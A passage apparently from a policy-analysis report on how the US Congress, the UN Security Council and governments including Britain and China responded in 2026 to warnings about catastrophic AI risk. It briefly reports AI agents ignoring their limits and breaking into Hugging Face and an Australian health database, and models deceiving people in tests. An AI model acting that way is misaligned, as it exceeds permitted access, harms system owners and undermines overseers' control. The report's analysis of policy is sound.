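The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reported that negotiators were considering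 letting the commerce secretary demand proof of a developer's precautions. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The coalition that wrote to the Senate opposed that part because Congress might replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Cruz described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", but the events that had alarmed Congress were incidents in which AI agents ignored their limits and a warning about self-improving AI. He may have picked the dangers that Republican colleagues would find easiest to accept, or the ones he believed in himself. A senator could vote for the bill he described without accepting that AI might escape control.

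Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It would also ban any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. This second part of the bill's definition of superintelligence is much wider than the definition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, because an AI that only equalled a well-educated adult could count.

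The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill's list of warning signs includes the ability to deceive humans. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator might apply the ban to products on sale today. Casar said that the pause would not apply to all AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, wanted "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

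Anthropic had been circulating a milder, confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, because outside evaluators would need no licence and the government would have to show a court that catastrophe was imminent. Imminence is hard to prove for a model that has not been released. Hubinger had put the chance of extinction above 10%, yet Anthropic, his employer, was asking for a law that would rarely let regulators intervene early. Anthropic might reply that a broad power to block models could be abused for political ends, and it had been the target of sudden export controls in June.

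By the end of September the bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee could not consider the bill until after the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already named President Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle to agreement. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

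### Who changed their mind

Most of the politicians pushing the strongest measures were already convinced before these events. Roe's analysis in January listed Sanders among the members who took AGI seriously. In March, before the Mythos announcement, he proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until the government could protect workers, privacy and "the future of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). He and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligent AI five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand one.

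Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had proposed rules covering loss of control well before these events. Lieu and Bill Foster, who led the effort to set up a House committee on AI, had both expressed concern for years, and all four members gained an audience over the summer.

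Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, is probably the clearest case of a politician changing her mind, because her earlier position is on record. In January Roe placed her among the members who spoke only or mainly about losing to China. By the end of the year she was calling for a pause on advanced AI and comparing it to nuclear technology, which the country had put limits on, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). She still worried about China, since she also wanted a ban on chip sales, but she no longer seemed to think that going faster was the answer.

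Cruz changed his position less. He had argued that regulation would hand the lead to China, but in September he was negotiating a law against catastrophic risks. He accepted that terrorists or hostile states might misuse AI to kill large numbers of people, which many people who doubt that AI could cause extinction also accept, and his statement about the bill did not mention loss of control. He also chaired the committee that would handle any such bill, so he may have been interested partly because he wanted to shape a law that others would otherwise write.

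On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader. He told them that experts saw a growing risk of a catastrophic incident "in the short term", and asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people directing the work (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He and Senator Banks both accepted that people might lose control of such a system, but Banks had urged the administration in May to reach almost the same capability before China did.

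In his letter, Hickenlooper attributed the forecast of catastrophe to experts and wrote that a new committee would help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI. The letter is good evidence that he thought the subject would win support among colleagues and voters, but weaker evidence of how likely he privately thinks a catastrophe is.

### Pressure from voters

By the autumn of 2026, leaders could no longer drop the subject of AI safety without upsetting many voters, as they could in 2025. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% wanted the government to set safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that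 more than half of the voters in November's midterm elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress.

These figures show that inaction is politically risky, but not which action voters want. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it would count voters worried about water together with voters worried about extinction. Hickenlooper's letter mentions energy bills, water and lost entry-level jobs alongside the warning of a catastrophic incident. A new senator could satisfy many of the same voters by making data centres pay more for electricity, without doing anything about loss of control.

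Even so, the polls make it safer for a worried politician to speak. Van Hollen made AI a central part of his challenge to Schumer (Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He needs his colleagues' votes to become party leader, so he evidently expected senators to welcome the subject, or at least not to laugh at him as earlier politicians had laughed at Brad Sherman.

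### Giving the subject a home

Several members of Congress proposed new committees on AI so that attention would outlast the headlines. Ben Ray Luján, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, called for a special Senate committee in late September (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper suggested one in his letter. Slotkin wanted a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. The plan Van Hollen sent Hickenlooper included a joint committee and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In the House, Foster and Lieu wanted a committee that could compel witnesses to testify. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to the idea, but Democrats on existing committees had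 reason to resist losing part of their work.

A committee with staff and the power to call witnesses would help keep attention on catastrophic risks and make someone responsible for remembering them. Nathan and Hyams found that nobody had that responsibility before 2023. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is a voluntary group of members. A caucus is easier to set up than a committee but much weaker, because it cannot force companies to answer questions. It does give a Republican who worries about AI safety some colleagues who openly share that concern.

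Whether such a committee meets in public would affect what politicians learn about one another. Hickok and Rotenberg criticise Schumer for holding much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI behind closed doors, and they also objected at the time. Their main concern is accountability, but secrecy also limits common knowledge. Senators who attend a closed forum may learn what their colleagues think, while staff, voters and members of the other chamber do not. An open hearing would let all of them see who was worried.

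### Accidents and briefings

Some of the officials whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed before 2023 expected governments to act only after a disaster, and the order of events in 2026 gives that view some support. Congress had heard warnings for years in briefings, commissioned studies and private meetings with campaigners, but Raw Story credited Mythos with getting its attention. Members then wrote more letters and bills on the subject in five months than had visibly resulted from three years of briefings.

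Politicians can be persuaded of the risk without a visible accident. Nobody died in any of the three events, one of them was a product announcement, and Banks wrote about loss of control in May, two months before the break-in. Accidents also don't explain who responded. Every member of Congress could read about the Hugging Face incident, but the people who proposed bans, shutdown powers and new committees were disproportionately those already interested in the risk. They knew the arguments and had advisers to call, and some had draft laws ready.

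This does not prove that briefings created that interest. Foster and Lieu both have technical training, so they may have become concerned with little help from campaigners. All senators could attend the general briefings of 2023, so those briefings can't easily explain why only some acted in 2026. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the events determined when Congress paid attention, while members' earlier conviction, whatever its source, helped determine who led and how far their proposals went.

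No law had passed after five months, but that is too soon to judge whether Congress will act only after a real disaster, as some people think. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though television viewers could see the oil on the beaches. From January, Democrats will control both chambers, and members such as Foster and Lieu, who were worried long before Mythos, will be in the majority. But the president opposes regulating AI and can veto what they pass.

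## The Security Council and heads of government, May to December 2026

President Trump's opposition to regulating AI constrained regulation abroad as well as in Congress. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger humanity. The British foreign secretary agreed, while the American delegate rejected any new system of global governance. By early December Britain, France and the UN secretary-general had all proposed ways to keep AI under control, but none bound any developer. Few of the governments that spoke denied that AI was dangerous, and they disagreed mainly about who should be allowed to limit it.

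### What the company heads told the Council

The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France held the rotating presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The summer's incidents were still in the news, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

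Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) describes the two men as pleading with the UN to regulate their technology. Altman was much more direct than in 2023, when a Senate committee had to press him to name his worst fear.

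The requests were milder than the warnings, and neither Amodei nor Altman asked the Council to slow AI down. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted governments to be able to measure what the most capable models can do and check that others keep their promises. He called for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Altman asked for common standards, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses.

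A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be the easiest of these to agree on, because an international convention has outlawed biological weapons since the 1970s, however people make them. A government could sign without accepting any new claim about AI. Agreeing to check one another's models would be much harder, because governments would have to let foreigners learn about some of their most valuable technology.

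Both men promised that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, and Altman said OpenAI had done so before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models within the previous week. Each company may have judged its new model safe enough, so the releases don't prove the warnings insincere. But the Council had no way to check, and Amodei claimed in the same speech that Anthropic had the industry's best record on preventing these risks.

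Altman also proposed the stricter rule that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He did not say who would judge the evidence.

Another guest, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a shared definition of an AI incident. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, yet he was the most sceptical of the four guests about frightening language. He thought that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions, and that the greatest danger was powerful AI in the hands of only a few companies or countries. He wanted more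 openness, including a requirement to publish full records of what AI agents do. More openness would also suit Hugging Face's business, because it hosts openly available models.

No Chinese company spoke. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, expected two to brief the Council, but Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, list only the four speakers above. The Chinese delegation therefore heard the warning from two American competitors, a Canadian scientist and the head of another American company.

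### How the governments replied

| Government | What its delegate said about the danger | What its delegate wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The company heads' warnings are right | One set of global safety standards |
| France | AI's abilities must not outrun people's ability to understand and control them | Rules and a governance system agreed within the UN |
| China | Safety matters as much as development | Open-source models, and freedom for each country to choose its technology |
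| Russia | AI carries risks, but it is counterproductive to consider only those | Human control defined by each country, and talks by consensus |
| United States | Worries about control do not justify a pause | No new global governance |

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the clearest endorsement. He said the company heads "are telling us in stark terms" that governments cannot leave it to them to prevent disaster. Barrot compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the atom at the start of the nuclear age. He wanted AI regulated as nuclear energy had been, so that countries could benefit from it and avoid the worst.

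China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his speech on rivalry over technology instead. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he warned countries against forming a technological "clique" and forcing others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He was plainly referring to the United States, which restricts China's access to advanced chips.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to the Security Council as the forum for AI. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) summarises his argument that Western countries dominate the Council and would use it to preserve their lead in AI. He wanted specialised UN bodies to handle the subject. Russia had also questioned the Council's role in 2023, when its delegate said that specialists should study AI first. It held the same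 position in 2026, after three years of study and a series of break-ins by AI agents.

Repkin endorsed human control, but his examples came from weapons policy: restricting the types of target a system may attack, limiting where and for how long it operates, and being able to switch it off. President Zelensky of Ukraine also asked for human control that week, because he feared that AI would soon decide what happens on the battlefield. Both men were thinking of machines that choose whom to kill, whereas Amodei mainly feared that AI's abilities would grow faster than its developers' ability to control them. All three could support a resolution in favour of "human control", so a researcher who counted supporters of the phrase would greatly overstate their agreement.

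### The American case

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He offered other countries a share in the benefits of American technology.

Trump had given the reasoning the day before, when he told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The United States already leads China "by a lot", he said, so a limit on the most advanced AI would hurt it more than any other country. He also expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and refused to "stifle" it. A global regulator would give countries that are behind a vote on how fast the leading country may go, and that country could not be sure its rivals were obeying the same rules.

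The kind of verification Amodei requested would address the worry about cheating, but nobody has yet built a system that could reliably check such a promise. Trump's argument, like other arguments for racing, also holds only if the winner can control what it builds.

Kratsios accepted that people worry about losing control of AI but rejected the proposed remedy. His administration's 2025 action plan had called for research on controlling AI, so he could believe the problem was real and still expect American companies to solve it better than an international body would. Trump came closer to disputing the danger itself. According to an ABC News headline, he called AI fears a "hoax", although he also promised the General Assembly that "we will be very careful". Few leaders expect more from AI than Trump does, but he sees very little danger in it.

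China and Russia accepted that AI has risks but rejected the idea that Western countries should lead the response. Britain and France accepted the danger and wanted common rules, but even they did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, which Altman and Amodei had also declined to support.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and again in Washington in September, where Xi arrived on the day of the Council meeting. Over those months Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the subject. In the days before the Washington visit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

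Accounts differ on what the two governments agreed. Bessent described an idea still under discussion. Two weeks after the visit, the Center on International Cooperation listed "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the week's main developments. Trump, meanwhile, told the General Assembly that the United States rejected international attempts to control AI. His statement is compatible with such a deal, since a promise between two countries to exchange warnings is not global governance. But a deal in principle is much less than a working arrangement, in which each government has decided which office sends the warnings and what they must contain.

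Exchanging warnings is a small measure, but it was the one that most of the main participants had in common. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all asked for something like it, and the American and Chinese governments were at least willing to discuss it. Leaders can support it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, because a government that fears only hackers would want to know about a rogue AI agent as much as one that fears extinction.

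The two countries had reached a similar agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything he wanted, because no general in either country was asking to hand that decision to a machine. Notification could require them to give up more, because a government that reports an incident reveals what its companies' systems can do and how badly they are guarded, and it may have to admit the failure to its own public.

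### What Chinese officials mean by control

Xi's call repeated an established position. In October 2023 he announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, under which developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. A Chinese standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which was more specific, in September 2024. Its list of future risks includes AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. This is loss of control in the full sense, stated more bluntly than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

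The committee's second version, in 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. The third version followed on 14 September 2026, nine days before the Council met. Zhang reports that the authorities revised the classification of risks and updated their recommendations for technical countermeasures and governance. But the frameworks are guidance, and a company that ignores them does not automatically break the law.

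The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who asks for AI *anquan* may be thinking about censorship, stolen data, foreign hackers or loss of control over AI. Only passages that describe a particular danger, like the framework's list, show that officials mean loss of control.

Analysts disagree about how much conviction lies behind such passages. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the concern was growing among China's leading scientists and had begun to reach the Communist Party's plans, but was still mixed with the wish to compete. The specialists who met privately in July 2026 were still divided.

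The diplomatic benefits are easy to see. When the American president rejects global rules, China can present itself as the responsible power at no cost, because the rules will not come into force without the United States. Fu's speech also shows how easily Chinese diplomats move from safety to chips and market access. On the other hand, officials wrote the frameworks largely for Chinese companies, and they had less to gain from impressing that audience. (They also published English translations, so foreigners were not entirely out of mind.)

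China's actions suggest that its concern about losing control of AI ranks below other goals. Fu asked the Council to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the model or be sure of switching it off. A government that expected to lose control of AI soon would presumably be wary of releasing weights. Most likely, Chinese officials think loss of control is possible and find it useful to say so, but worry more about falling behind. The American commission led by Eric Schmidt ranked the two dangers the same way in 2021.

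### Britain's turn

The British government went further than any other in recognising catastrophic AI risk during 2026. In early July Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, prepared a speech describing AI as potentially the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). She compared AI to nuclear weapons, on which countries had cooperated only after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain her concern, because OpenAI disclosed it only two weeks later.

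In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that governments must listen when the AI industry itself warns of a threat to humanity. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" between America, Europe and China, the Norwegian news agency NTB reported. His government had just declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Burnham therefore accepted the danger but was looking for a remedy other than the ban that more than 70 British politicians had proposed.

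He was more alarmed by the end of November. The directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November, and he had them publish the letter the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. The directors also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. If they are right, Altman's rule about strong evidence would already forbid OpenAI from building its next major model.

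The letter described how much of AI development AI systems had taken over. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding equity. Burnham had also called Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend to ask how worried they were.

On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it could build itself without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact:

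- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

Britain would seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

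The guardrails describe results but not how to achieve them. Burnham wanted people to be able to step in when an AI system goes wrong, but his own institute had just told him that nobody knows how to guarantee how such a system will behave. The list does not cover what a developer should do if it can't meet the standard. The institute was due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

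The letter probably sharpened a concern Burnham already had. Its timing makes it look decisive, but he had already been repeating the industry's warnings for two months. He also had other reasons to speak. A cyberattack had hit the work and pensions department the week before, and he thought AI had helped the attackers. That would be people misusing AI, while the letter was about AI that people cannot control. Still, few heads of government had their own technical staff who could tell them in writing that the safety methods do not work.

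Other parts of the British government sounded less worried. Three days before Burnham's appearance, a Foreign Office minister answered a question in Parliament about Britain's priorities for AI security at the G20. The minister promised action on the "most critical risks to drive adoption and enable growth", put off the details until after the Miami summit, and did not mention loss of control (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States can block a compact there as easily as it can reject one at the UN.

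### Calls without deadlines

Smaller groups of countries tried to act without waiting for the United States and China. Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI on 21 September, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. In the same month, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked the countries that develop AI to agree on red lines.

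The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decline a test while keeping its promise. The Paris Call has no common limit on acceptable risk and, unlike the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024, no deadline. Google's absence is poor evidence of what its leaders believe, since Hassabis had signed the much stronger extinction statement in 2023.

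On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. In September he had listed runaway AI, climate change and inequality as "three existential threats", though including inequality makes it hard to know how literally he meant "existential". His term was due to end on 31 December, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.

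### Whether talks teach anyone

In the General Assembly's debate in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, before ChatGPT. The count is better evidence that interest in AI had spread than that delegates recognised a catastrophic risk. The UN's own summary of the speeches covers access to AI as well as control and accountability, and many delegates were probably asking for a share of the technology.

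Members seem to have learned little from the Security Council meeting. Ministers arrived with prepared speeches, and the American, Chinese and Russian positions were familiar from earlier meetings. The meeting's main effect was to make it common knowledge that Britain believed the company heads, which is useful to officials who were already worried but does not amount to persuading others.

Longer negotiations can do more, as they did with missile defence. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that systems for shooting down nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought defence was moral and attack was not. But in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each side to two missile-defence sites.

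The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that the idea had spread between the two countries. American strategists developed it, scientists from both countries debated it at private conferences from the early 1960s, and official negotiators took it up from 1969. The negotiators also learned some more basic facts. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, because their own military had not told them the details.

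Sceptics explain the treaty differently. By 1972 the United States had started building a more advanced missile defence, while the Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly, so a limit suited Soviet leaders whether or not McNamara's argument had convinced them. That is a fair objection to Adler's account of why they signed, but it doesn't affect Newhouse's story, because the civilians learned facts about their own country's weapons from the other side whatever their leaders' motives.

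Those negotiators met for two and a half years and had to agree on exactly what counted as a missile-defence radar, whereas the ministers at the Security Council met for an afternoon and did not have to agree on anything. The closest counterpart to those negotiations in 2026 is the planned dialogue between the United States and China, particularly if it includes both diplomats and engineers who understand the models. During the missile negotiations, Soviet and American officials also agreed that from 1971 each side had to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war.

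A similar agreement on AI would force officials to decide which events to report. OpenAI's agents broke into another American company in July, and an official in Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. The Australian health database is a harder case because the agent entered a foreign government's system. If the database had been Chinese, the official would have had to establish within hours whether someone had ordered the intrusion, whether the agent was still running, and whether anyone could stop it. An official who had never taken loss of control seriously would have to learn what it looks like before writing the notice.
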